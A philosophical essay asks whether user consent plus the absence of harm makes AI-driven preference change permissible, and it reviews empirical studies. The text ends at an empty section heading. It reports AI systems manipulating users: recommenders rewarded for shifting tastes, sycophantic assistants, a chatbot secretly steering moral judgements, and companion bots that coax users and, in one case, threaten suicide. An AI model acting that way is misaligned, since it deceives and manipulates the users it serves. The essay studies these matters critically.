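# Is Consent Enough to Make AI-Driven Preference Change Permissible?

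## The question and the argument from consent and no harm

AI-driven preference change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake, caused in substantial part by an AI system's choice of what to show, say or suggest. The debate most often concerns two kinds of software. A recommender system predicts how each user will respond to items such as videos, posts or products, and uses those predictions to select and rank them. A personalised assistant is a conversational system that adapts to one user over time through memory or learning. Both can give people new tastes, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask when that is acceptable. One natural answer, for anyone who thinks adults may run their own lives, is that the change is permissible if the user consented to it and it harmed nobody.

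### Three cases

A woman who has always found running dull asks her assistant to help her learn to enjoy it. The assistant suggests short routes by the river, finds her a beginners' group and asks after each run what she liked about it. By spring she looks forward to her runs and would miss them if she stopped.

Another user accepts the terms of a social media app whose feed ranks posts and clips by how likely she is to open them. In January she mostly reads long articles there, but by December she prefers short videos. Nobody at the company set out to change her taste, and she is content with what she watches.

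Another case is a user who accepted her assistant's terms, which mention "personalised suggestions". A coffee company sponsors the assistant. Over several months, the company's brand turns up in the assistant's recipes, shopping lists and small talk, and she acquires a real taste for the coffee. It is as good as the one she bought before and costs no more.

The runner asked for the change she got. In the feed case, the change is a drift that nobody requested or planned. This may well be the usual situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it. In the sponsor case, somebody planned the change for the sponsor's benefit. Each of the women agreed to something, and none seems worse off.

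Permission already helps distinguish some of these cases. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, a voluntary or self-initiated change that people generally welcome, with manipulation, which an outside party carries out deliberately and without the target's permission. The running case is plainly self-development. The sponsor case is harder to classify, because whether the user gave permission depends on how much two words in a contract can authorise. The feed case fits neither description, since the user did not start the change and nobody else was trying to cause it.

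### Preferences, beliefs, habits and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's evaluation of one thing in comparison with another. A traveller who would rather have a window seat than an aisle seat on every trip has a preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists distinguish preference from desire, which has a single object. Wanting a sandwich is a desire, while ranking it above soup is a preference. The paper's own working definition is much broader and includes emotional reactions and habits. The narrow sense, a lasting ranking, is more useful for the question of consent because it separates what a person wants from what she happens to do.

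Some economists have tried to remove that separation. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. On that view, two people who would make the same choices from any set of options have the same preferences, even if one loves her morning run and the other runs only out of habit.

The runner's case shows how a change in preference differs from a change in belief, habit or a single choice. If the assistant had told her that running lowers blood pressure and she had taken it up for her health, her belief would have changed, but not her wish for health. If it had sent a reminder at seven each morning until she went out without thinking, liking running no better than before, she would have a new habit. A voucher for one race would have changed a single choice. In the actual case, she enjoys running and would still want to run if the health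 benefits turned out to be a myth and the reminders stopped. A man who found opera tedious at twenty and goes alone, for pleasure, at fifty has changed in the same way.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, use two lottery tickets to distinguish a change in information from a change in fundamental preferences. A person has no reason to favour either ticket until she learns that the left one is the winner, and then she wants it badly. She wanted to win all along, and only her information is new. They call a preference fundamental when no other preference of hers grounds or justifies it, and the changes at issue here are of fundamental preferences. Information can still cause such changes. Their example is a sociable person who loses all taste for company after learning of a death from a letter. His new preference does not follow from what he learned. So a company's reply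 that its assistant "only gave information" does not show that the assistant left its users' fundamental preferences unchanged.

Some people doubt that preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are stable and universal. They explained changing fashions by saying that people always want social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide. One could likewise describe the feed user as someone who always wanted easy amusement and has found a better supply. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that we need not accept such a model just because it fits the data, since many incompatible models fit the same data. That seems right, but it also means that an observer with only the user's click history could not tell whether she had acquired a new taste or found a new way to satisfy an old one.

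Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as a loop in which each shapes the other, so people often start doing something before they come to like it. A user who agrees to a few prompts may therefore be agreeing to the start of a larger change in their preferences.

### The moral terms and the argument

The relevant kind of consent releases people from duties, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021) puts it. A neighbour who lends you her bicycle frees you from the duty to leave it alone. Consent has this effect only when it is valid, which roughly means that a competent person gives it freely and with enough knowledge, and that it covers the act in question.

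*Harm* (Hanna 2015) sets out the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened. For example, a waiter who spills soup on a laptop harms its owner, who would otherwise have a working machine. Applying the account requires some measure of "better off", which the account does not supply.

A wrong is an act that breaches a moral duty. A flatmate who reads your diary wrongs you, even if you never find out and your life goes no differently. An act is permissible when, everything considered, no duty forbids it. Taking the last free seat on a bus, for example, is permissible. An act is pro tanto wrong when some feature of it counts morally against it, though other considerations can outweigh that feature. Breaking a lunch date is pro tanto wrong, but it is still the right thing to do if a stranger needs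 driving to hospital.

With these terms the consent argument is short:

1. An act to which the affected person validly consents, and which harms no one, is permissible.
2. Some AI-driven preference change meets both conditions.
3. So that preference change is permissible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is modest, because premise 2 covers only *some* preference change, and the running case might be enough to make that premise true. A company that wants to defend its feed or its sponsored assistant needs the much stronger claim that those particular products meet both conditions.

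A critic could challenge Premise 1 by showing that building a taste in someone to benefit a sponsor is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts morally against an act. Consent and the absence of harm would then not be enough to make the act permissible. The conclusion could still hold in a given case, because something else might outweigh the objection.

### Where its appeal comes from

Premise 1 derives from the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill protects "liberty of tastes and pursuits", including conduct that affects other people "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". This protection seems to cover both a woman who wants to become someone who likes running and a firm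 that helps her.

But Mill was writing about compulsion, whether through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. He allows us to remonstrate, reason and plead with someone about conduct that nobody may forbid. Where enforcement would cause greater evils than it prevents, he wants people to judge their own conduct, and to do so more strictly because no one else will judge it. An act that nobody may stop may therefore still be wrong. The harm principle supports a conclusion about interference, whereas premise 1 is a claim about right and wrong.

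Whether an act is wrong does not settle whether the law should forbid it. Lying to a friend about why you missed her birthday is probably wrong, but no sensible legislator would ban it. Driving fast on an empty road at dawn may wrong nobody, but a speed limit can still be justified because the police cannot sort the harmless cases from the rest. Even harm does not settle what the law should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill treats harm to others as a pro tanto reason to regulate, which is outweighed if the regulation would do more damage than the conduct. Someone could therefore accept the consent argument for the sponsor case and still favour a disclosure rule, or reject the argument and oppose a ban.

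Mill's readers also disagree about what he meant by harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Mill takes a harm to be a setback to important interests in which a person has rights. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* rejects this and argues that violating a right is sufficient for harm, but that bad effects can be harms even when no right is violated. The dispute affects how demanding the condition "harms no one" is in the consent argument. If every violation of a right is a harm, the flatmate with the diary has harmed you after all, and a defender of the sponsored assistant must show that it violated no right before she can call it harmless. If harm means only being worse off, as it does here, the no-harm condition is easier to meet and the argument depends more on premise 1.

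The other source of the argument's appeal is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* ("a willing person suffers no wrong"). *The Volenti Maxim* (Schaber 2020) states it as the view that an act does not wrong someone who validly consents to it. *Consent and Normativity* reports that philosophers and ordinary people almost universally agree that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. Mill accepted the maxim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on him illustrates it with boxing. A boxer whose nose is broken has been harmed, but if he took the risk willingly, he has no complaint against his opponent.

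Even so, the maxim does not fully support premise 1. It implies only that the act does not wrong *the person who consented*. To be permissible, the act must also wrong nobody else and must not be wrong in some way that wrongs no one in particular. The condition that no one comes to harm is supposed to rule out these other wrongs. In *Volenti goes to market*, Goodin objects to a similar argument, that free markets do no wrong because they consist of deals between consenting adults. He says it takes the maxim out of its legal context. In a dispute between two parties, a court may reasonably set aside most wrongs that come from third parties, but markets are full of third parties.

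Finally, people change one another's preferences all the time. A teacher hopes her pupils will come to love poetry, a friend takes you to jazz clubs until you no longer mind them, and a novel leaves its reader wanting a different sort of life. Some institutions do it as policy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites public health work on smoking and substance use, where practitioners regard shaping preferences as legitimate. If all this is acceptable, it is hard to see why the same effect would be wrong when software produces it.

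The comparison shows that causing someone to want something new is not wrong in itself, but it gives little support to an argument from *consent*. Young pupils cannot validly consent to what school does to their tastes, and Mill excludes children from his principle for a related reason. Friends rarely ask for consent before influencing each other. Public health campaigns rest on a different justification, the claim that addiction and misinformation have already distorted what people want. Nor is an influence permissible just because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but that this does not entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the closing doors. The nearest precedent for the sponsor case is advertising, whose moral standing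 is also disputed. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", while the philosopher Robert Arrington thought it very seldom manipulates anyone.

### Three claims about consent

Much confusion in this area comes from running together different claims about what consent does.

One claim is that consent is *necessary*, so that nobody may change another person's preferences without it. As a general rule this is false, because the friend with the jazz records does nothing wrong by changing someone's taste without consent. The rule might hold for companies with powerful software, but that would need a separate defence. The consent argument does not rely on the necessity claim, though critics sometimes do. If the feed user never validly agreed to the drift in her taste, premise 2 fails in her case, but critics still need the necessity claim, or some other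 objection, to conclude that the drift was wrong.

A much stronger claim is that consent alone is sufficient, whatever harm follows. The volenti maxim lends this some support, since it covers injuries such as a boxer's broken nose. Mill did not go that far. He denied that anyone should be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale gives up all later use of the liberty that justified letting him choose. *Consent to Harm* (2009) asks whether we should accept the maxim at all, and whether violations of dignity are harms to which no one can consent.

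The consent argument requires only that consent is enough to make an act permissible *when the act harms nobody*. This claim is weaker than the claim that consent is always enough, so it is harder to refute. The slavery contract is not a counterexample, because it leaves the slave worse off. A counterexample would have to be an act that is wrong even though it harms nobody and the person has validly consented to it.

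### Where the argument can fail

Premise 2 can be challenged in several ways. The user may not have validly consented, either because she did not understand what she was accepting or because the terms did not cover what happened to her. She may also consent to the next stage of a change because of preferences the system has already shaped. Harm may be hard to see. The feed user is content, but she now judges her evenings by the taste the feed gave her, and she might have judged them differently by the taste she had in January. The change may also harm other people even if she is satisfied. Philosophers commonly hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so consent in the sponsor case is in doubt even if the user read all the terms.

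A more basic objection to Premise 1 is that there may be harmless wrongdoing, in the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's phrase, that the victim's consent does not make permissible. Schaber argues that some duties are "consent-insensitive", meaning that the person to whom we owe them cannot release us from them. If such a duty governs how we may change what others want, the coffee drinker could consent freely and with full information, lose nothing by the change, and still have a complaint against the company that arranged it.

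## How AI systems change what people want

How the feed user's and the coffee drinker's tastes changed partly determines what they could have agreed to. People come to like things because they encounter them repeatedly, do them often, hear them described attractively or get approval for liking them. An AI system can provide all of these influences many times a day and tailor them to one person.

### Exposure, repetition, framing and approval

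People rarely acquire a taste for things they never encounter. A social media feed has far more posts than anyone will read, so the ranking largely determines what users see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts that each of several hundred X users would see with the platform's ranking algorithm and the first 100 they would see in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. With the algorithm, posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often and posts from entertainment accounts about a fifth more often.

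*Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments on how behaviour influences preference. After choosing one option over another, people valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The coffee drinker probably had no strong views about brands, so she may come to like the sponsor's coffee slightly more each time she accepts it on her shopping list.

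Framing usually affects how someone evaluates an option at the moment of choosing, and the effect may be gone an hour later. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they heard how many patients survive it than when they heard how many die, although the numbers were the same. But framing can also lead to a longer-lasting change. If an assistant describes a run as "twenty minutes by the river" and the user goes because it sounds pleasant, the user may come to like running by doing it. Asking a question can also affect preferences, because people often form them on the spot when asked about them. The runner's assistant asked after each run what she had liked about it, and answering may have helped her to like it.

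A conversational assistant can also approve of its user, or appear to, and its training encourages this. Developers commonly ask people which of several replies is better, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that this can lead to sycophancy, in which an assistant favours agreement or flattery over accuracy. If an assistant calls a user's third slow jog "brilliant", the reason may be that raters gave higher marks to encouraging replies.

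### The loop between prediction and taste

A recommender system updates its predictions about a user each time she opens or skips an item. If the items it shows her change her taste, her later responses partly reflect its earlier selections, and those responses then guide what it selects next.

Suppose a feed shows a user 100 items a week. She opens 60 per cent of the articles and 50 per cent of the clips, but after a week of only clips she would open 80 per cent of them. A system that counts only this week's openings would show her articles, because it scores 60 with articles and 50 with clips. Over ten weeks, she would open 600 items if the feed showed only articles. If it showed only clips, she would open 50 in the first week and 80 in each of the other nine, a total of 770. A system that counts openings over ten weeks therefore scores higher by showing clips and changing what she likes.

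*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an incentive for recommender systems to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The incentive arises when developers train a recommender for long-run results, for example by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices towards whatever has earned a higher score.

A system can also gain by making people easier to predict, a point that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a user opens a share *p* of the clips she sees, the best guess about whether she will open the next one is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If she opens half of them, the system can do no better than a coin toss, but if she opens either 90 per cent or 10 per cent,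 it can be right nine times in ten. So a system that predicts well may have a user who loves what she sees, or one who has narrowed her interests until she ignores nearly everything.

None of this requires anyone to want the user to change. "Incentive" here means only that an outcome raises the score. Training keeps whichever way of selecting items has scored higher, which in the feed example is the one with the clips. The engineers could easily have asked for more openings without thinking about articles or clips. The software doesn't need to represent the user's taste either, as long as it detects that a run of clips tends to come before a lot of openings.

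Training a system to be short-sighted, or "myopic", so that it counts only the next response, takes away the reward for changing the user, but the change can still come as a side effect. In the example above, the remedy works because the myopic system stays with articles. But if the user starts out opening 61 per cent of the clips, the myopic system shows her clips to get one extra opening this week, and her taste moves just as it did before. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* makes the same point. It proposes that designers estimate how a system would shift preferences before they release it, and train it to avoid unwanted shifts, though somebody then has to decide which shifts are unwanted.

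The early evidence for the loop came from computer simulations, including work by Ray Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2021. These simulations showed that the loop can work if users respond in certain ways, but not how strongly real people respond. A company's own records may not show this either. *Solutions to preference manipulation* notes that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, whether the users have changed by themselves, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A rising click rate on short videos could result from any of these. To tell them apart, researchers have to assign people to different systems at random.

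### Switching a feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. At the start, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 users in the United States.

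Switching the algorithm *on* made people more conservative. After seven weeks, those who had switched from the chronological feed differed from those who stayed on it by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy attitudes and views on current news, which is a small but not trivial effect for that period. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

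Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts that users follow. People who were new to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If the feed user turned her algorithm off in December, she might likewise find her chronological feed full of people who make short videos, whom she had followed while the algorithm was on.

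This is only indirect evidence that switching off the algorithm fails to undo its effect, because the researchers never moved anyone onto it and then off again. The people they moved off had been using it for an unknown time, and most had probably never touched the default setting, whereas the chronological users had deliberately chosen theirs. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it. Opinions might also take longer than seven weeks to drift back.

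It is also unclear whether these were changes in preference. Whom people follow is behaviour, and views about a war or a criminal investigation are largely beliefs and judgements. The ranking of policy issues comes closest to a preference, but someone may rank crime higher because her feed has led her to believe there is more of it. In that case her information has changed, but her fundamental preferences may not have. The experiment did not measure changes in taste, such as the feed user's move from long reading to clips.

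The experiment also cannot show whether anyone intended X's algorithm to favour conservative posts. It did so in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, but an earlier study found that it already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can also argue with its user. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a five-minute discussion could move a moral judgement. The participants were 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong (average age about 23). They rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly at her job. After rating each of four acts, they discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings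 below 5. After rating each of the other four, they talked with a neutral chatbot about topics such as cats and dogs. They rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. For the 26 participants with whom it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

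The design makes it hard to separate persuasion from regression to the mean, though. The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ones up, and chance alone would push them in the same directions. Someone who gives an act an 8 in a severe moment will tend to give it a lower number next time, whatever happens in between. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the high and low ratings in the neutral condition. Neither set changed over the five minutes, so the immediate effect was probably real. By the two-week follow-up, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, while those in the persuasion condition stayed at their new level. The persuasion may well have lasted, but some of the drop over two weeks would probably have happened without it.

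Another problem is that the neutral chatbot never discussed the act. Thinking about a case for five minutes may make people more moderate even if nobody tries to persuade them. The researchers could have ruled out both this explanation and regression to the mean by choosing the direction of persuasion at random.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That inference is weak, because people can like someone even when they notice he is steering them. Noticing might not have protected participants anyway, since users of biased writing assistants in another study shifted their attitudes even after a warning.

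The experiment concerns moral judgements about particular acts, which the researchers chose because people found them moderately immoral, so their judgements could still change. Judgements about how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently. The phrase "moral values" in the paper's title is therefore rather too broad. The researchers instructed the chatbot to bring up mitigating factors, such as the pressure someone was under. A participant who became more lenient towards the manager may value fairness as much as before but have thought of more excuses for him. The study does not measure tastes.

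### Wanting more and liking less

The closest evidence on what people want comes from a study of chatbots as companions. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two normally go together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps playing a phone game that stopped being fun weeks ago.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this separation in randomised trials with 3,534 people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, altered one language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to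 ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because users of the warm versions had grown used to them and users of the cold ones had begun to enjoy theirs. But the difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warm versions reporting more sadness when conversations ended. They also finished with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Using the warm versions for four weeks had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

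These are averages, and most people did not follow the worrying pattern of wanting their chatbot more while liking it less. That pattern appeared in 23 per cent of participants, while about 45 per cent came to both like and want their chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person will come to want it more and like it less.

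This seems closer to preference change than anything in the other experiments, since people who plan to seek out AI company have probably come to prefer it to some other way of spending an evening. It still looks different from the running case, where enjoyment and wanting grew together. The evidence is also mostly self-reported feelings and plans. Nobody checked whether participants went on to find AI companions, and their sadness rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. The nearest thing to a behavioural test was an optional goodbye, which 44 per cent chose to say even though it took some of their own time.

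The chatbot's ability to remember earlier conversations made little difference, which is surprising if personal data is what makes an assistant influential. This may be because warmth alone gives an impression of personal attention. Participants felt that the warm versions knew them better even when those versions had no memory.

The results also help to explain how developers can create such assistants without planning to. Developers usually collect ratings from single conversations, where warmth appeals most. Training on those ratings, like training a short-sighted recommender on clicks, rewards the immediate response. It favours a manner that people enjoy less over the weeks, even as they become more attached to it.

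Companies sometimes also have a commercial interest in changing what people want. The makers of AI companions, for example, profit when users invest in the relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users into staying longer and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when a user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common this behavior is, and it describes what the companions did more than how users' preferences changed.

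### When users ask for the influence

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use by having a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of them work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically her own, or act against her values. They mostly counted potential rather than confirmed cases, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand or did afterwards.

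Only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, and severe cases of the other kinds were rarer. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' in over 95 per cent of cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

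In most of these conversations, the user asked Claude whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was "toxic", and she accepted its verdict. She did not ask for new standards of what to expect from a partner, although her request for an opinion may look like consent to that influence.

The researchers found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. Several sent messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had clearly changed. Their method could hardly have detected one, because it relied on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted Claude's view of her marriage would have nothing to regret.

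Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these distortions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. According to Anthropic's own summary, ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs, but users who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. People who rate conversations are not typical users, so these figures are only suggestive. The study also found, consistent with this, that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

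### Effects over years

The feed user's taste took a year to change, but the longest of these experiments lasted about seven weeks, and the Hong Kong participants gave their last ratings after two. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, potentially distorting exchanges became more common from late 2024 to late 2025. They did not follow the same people through that year, so the increase may instead reflect a change in which users gave ratings.

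Longer studies would be difficult to run. Tastes change with age and circumstances anyway, so a researcher who follows one group for five years cannot tell how much of the change the software caused. She would need to keep similar people on different systems throughout, and the companies would keep altering those systems. Gauthier and colleagues could not be sure that X had left its algorithm unchanged for even seven weeks.

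We also can't learn from short experiments whether the effects would fade or last. The people in Kirk's trial tired of the warm chatbots, and a taste that comes from a feed might fade in the same way. It might instead last, because the user follows new accounts, loses the habit of reading long texts, and makes friends who send her clips.

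## What valid consent requires, and whether users can give it

Premise 2 of the consent argument requires valid consent, and clicking "agree" may not be enough. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) describes consent as a seemingly magical power to change, by a mere decision, what another person has a right to do. Consent releases others only from duties they owe to the person who gives it, so the runner can't consent on behalf of a partner who now spends Sunday mornings alone.

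Most of the careful work on valid consent concerns patients. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) divides the requirement of "enough knowledge" into whether the other party has disclosed the relevant facts and whether the person has understood them. He intends his account to apply outside medicine too. Besides competence, freedom, knowledge and scope, many settings require that the person be able to withdraw her consent.

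### Competence and pressure

Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that many Western legal systems presume that adults can make their own medical decisions. All three women are adults and nothing suggests that they lack this ability, though a twelve-year-old with the same feed might lack it.

People can also lose the capacity to consent temporarily. Dougherty imagines a physician who gives a patient a sedative to calm her. The sedative makes her less concerned about risks, and she agrees to an operation he proposes. Her consent is invalid because the person who wants to rely on it weakened her judgement. An assistant would raise a similar worry if it flattered a user through a long conversation and then asked for wider permissions at two in the morning, though flattery is much weaker than a sedative.

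Threats also invalidate consent. If a police officer threatens an innocent man with prison unless he joins a research study, his signature gives the researchers no permission. Under a popular test of coercion that Dougherty describes, someone is coerced if refusing would leave her below a baseline, such as the situation she would be in if everyone did their duty by her. App terms are usually "accept or go away", which may feel like pressure, but a new user who refuses the feed's terms is where she was before she opened the app. The answer is less clear when a company changes its terms after someone has kept ten years of photographs and all her club's notices on the app, because it depends on whether she had a claim to keep them. Neither the feed user nor the coffee drinker was in that position when she signed up, so their consent seems voluntary enough.

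### What the user has to know

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018) argues that valid consent requires a person to understand what she is authorising, as well as to be competent and act voluntarily. To consent to a change in her preferences, she might need to understand that her tastes are likely to change, in what direction, by what means, and who stands to benefit.

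In Dougherty's example, a surgeon proposes to remove a man's prostate without mentioning that this will make him sterile. The man signs the form, although he is unwilling to become sterile. Dougherty argues that the surgeon cannot defend himself by pointing to the signature, since he got it by withholding information he had a duty to disclose. On this account, we should ask whether the user agreed *because* the company withheld information.

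A reader who loves long articles might well refuse a feed if she knew that it could leave her preferring clips. She would not learn this from a line such as "your experience may change over time." She needs to know that her preferences may change and roughly in what direction. The runner knows both because she chose the direction herself.

The means usually matter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that nobody can be "fully informed" in the sense of knowing every fact, and that people who join a drug trial don't need to know much about the history of the disease. Similarly, the runner doesn't need to know how talking about a run makes it more enjoyable. But she would need to know about a method she would object to, such as the assistant inventing a rival her age who runs twice as far.

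People often care more about who benefits from something than about how it works. Participants in medical trials tend to overestimate how much a trial will help them, partly because they think its aim is to treat them when its aim is to produce knowledge. Bioethicists call this the "therapeutic misconception". The coffee drinker makes much the same mistake. She assumes the brand in her recipes was chosen for her benefit, so she has no reason to be as skeptical of it as she would be of an advertising poster.

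How much a company must disclose depends on the standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes three used in medical law. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose whatever doctors conventionally disclose. Applied to software, this would let the industry decide how little to say, and American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it even for doctors. Under the reasonable person standard, the doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent. Under the individual standard, the doctor must disclose what the particular patient would find pertinent, even if that patient's priorities are unusual. A company with millions of users can hardly find out what each one cares about, so the reasonable person standard seems fairest. It would require the company to disclose that a sponsor is paying for the suggestions, since I expect almost any user would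 want to know.

Dougherty's account helps the companies a little. A physician who withholds a fact does not thereby invalidate the patient's consent if the fact would have made no difference to the decision. The patient can still complain of negligence, because the physician took the risk that it would make a difference.

The feed company could also argue that it didn't know its users' tastes would change. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew that radium was dangerous, with one who does it in 2000 and doesn't mention the danger. Only the later researcher has breached a duty to disclose. Nobody at the feed company planned the drift towards clips, but an unplanned side effect can still be foreseeable. By 2021 computer scientists had published warnings that recommenders could shift their users' tastes. A company that ranks posts in 2026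 may not know how any one person's tastes will change, but it can know that they may change and tell users so.

### Clicks, general permissions and requests

Hardly anyone reads terms and conditions, but Dougherty thinks this need not make consent invalid. If the terms are of reasonable length and we skip them, we take responsibility for our ignorance, like a pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign beside a waste site and walks on. So if the feed's terms had stated on one clear page that users often drift towards short videos, the feed user could not complain that she never read it. This principle would not cover forty pages of legal prose. It also does not help justify what the coffee company did, because the coffee drinker could have read every word of her terms without learning about the sponsor.

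Hurd puts more weight on what goes on in the user's head. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd 2005), a review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, she treats consent as a choice, so a gesture that looks like consent may not be consent. In her example, a legal case from 1891, a woman joined a line of immigrants who were receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that she was about to get an injection. The doctor reasonably thought that she agreed, but Hurd says that he still violated her rights and that his mistake only excuses him. A company that relied on a user's click could offer the same excuse, but it would be weaker than the doctor's because everyone in the business knows that people click without reading.

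Someone who clicks blindly has usually agreed to something, though, and we need a way to tell what. In a case Dougherty discusses, Taylor asks Cameron, "I'd like to surprise you by doing something to you unannounced. May I?" and Cameron says yes. Cameron doesn't know what is coming, but has a rough sense of the kinds of things people do as surprises. If Taylor then throws a punch, Cameron can reasonably protest that the agreement didn't cover it.

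The phrase "personalised suggestions" works in the same way. A user who accepts it probably has in mind suggestions that fit her interests, perhaps including some bad ones. That doesn't cover a months-long effort to give her a taste for whichever brand pays most, even though each mention of the coffee was literally a suggestion.

The coffee company might reply that she doesn't care which brand she drinks. This argument has some force, because Westen holds that a person can consent by being indifferent enough to something to leave it to others. But he also requires her to appreciate the nature of the thing she is indifferent to, and not caring about coffee brands is different from not caring whether a company is trying to profit by changing your tastes. Many people who don't care which brand they drink would be annoyed by a company doing that.

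Consent can still be valid when it is very general. In another of Dougherty's cases, a nurse tells a patient that the doctor will take cells from her stomach. The patient thinks the nurse is confused and that the doctor will only take photographs, but says she is happy with either. Her consent to the biopsy is valid despite her false belief, because she understood what a biopsy would be and agreed to it as one possibility. By the same reasoning, a user who tells a music app, "Change my taste any way you like, I'm bored with it", can validly consent to becoming a fan of Bulgarian folk singing, because she has understood that her taste may change and has left the direction open. But someone who ticks a box for "personalisation" has normally agreed only that the software may use what it knows about her taste.

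The runner's request, "Help me learn to enjoy running", is more specific than either of these. It covers the river routes and the beginners' group, but not making her ashamed of her body until running comes as a relief.

### Are AI systems too open-ended?

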